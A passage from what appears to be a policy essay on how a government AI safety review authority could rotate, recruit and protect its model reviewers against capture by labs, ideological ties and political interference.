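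This rotation schedule would loosen a reviewer's ties to any one lab, but not to the industry. The reviewer would spend all 15 years dealing with the same five companies. Engineers change jobs too, so a reviewer might find someone from the first lab running the safety team at the third. Every lab would also be a possible employer, and the patent evidence suggests that officials may favour firms they merely hope to join. If 15% of reviewers left each year, 39% would be gone before their first posting ended, and only about 9% would complete all five postings.

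Reviewers can also be loyal to a movement. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some outside evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI catastrophe. Such ties could make a reviewer too strict towards AI in general or too trusting of a lab run by people with the same beliefs. But the ties do not show that any particular review is biased, and excluding everyone who has them would remove many of the people who have studied the dangers longest.

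There are few other places to recruit. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* says the strongest independent testing comes from a few small organisations, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which depend on whatever access they can negotiate. The authority could recruit more widely by reserving one place in each team of four for someone from another field, such as aircraft safety or infectious disease, who would return to that field afterwards. That person would need more help with the technology but have less reason to please an AI company.

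### Who controls the moves

A political chief can use rotation to remove a reviewer who will not approve a favoured model or fault a critic's model. In June 2017 the Interior Department ordered dozens of senior executives into new jobs. One of them, Joel Clement, had warned publicly about the dangers climate change posed to Alaskan villages, and the department moved him to an office that collects oil and gas royalties. Officials said such moves made better use of executives' skills. In 2018 the department's inspector general reported that the department had reassigned 27 executives without documenting its reasons, so investigators could not determine whether it had followed the law.

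A fixed rotation schedule would make it easier to spot when a reviewer is moved for improper reasons. The authority could publish the dates in advance, fill each vacancy by public lottery and let reviewers finish any review already under way. Moving a reviewer before the scheduled date would require written reasons, with a copy to the Government Accountability Office. A lottery would also stop the chief from sending the harshest reviewers to a developer the chief dislikes. If four of the 20 reviewers were known allies of the chief, the chance of a lottery putting all four on a particular four-person team would be 1 in 4,845.

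Some reviewers would have to be moved early, for instance because they had begun negotiating for a job with the developer. A chief could invent a similar reason to move a reviewer, or dismiss them instead. In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to put career staff who influence policy into a category with weaker protection from dismissal, and an administration might argue that AI reviewers belong there. The law should therefore require the authority to keep a departing reviewer's test results and draft findings in the model's file, where a successor could not delete them.
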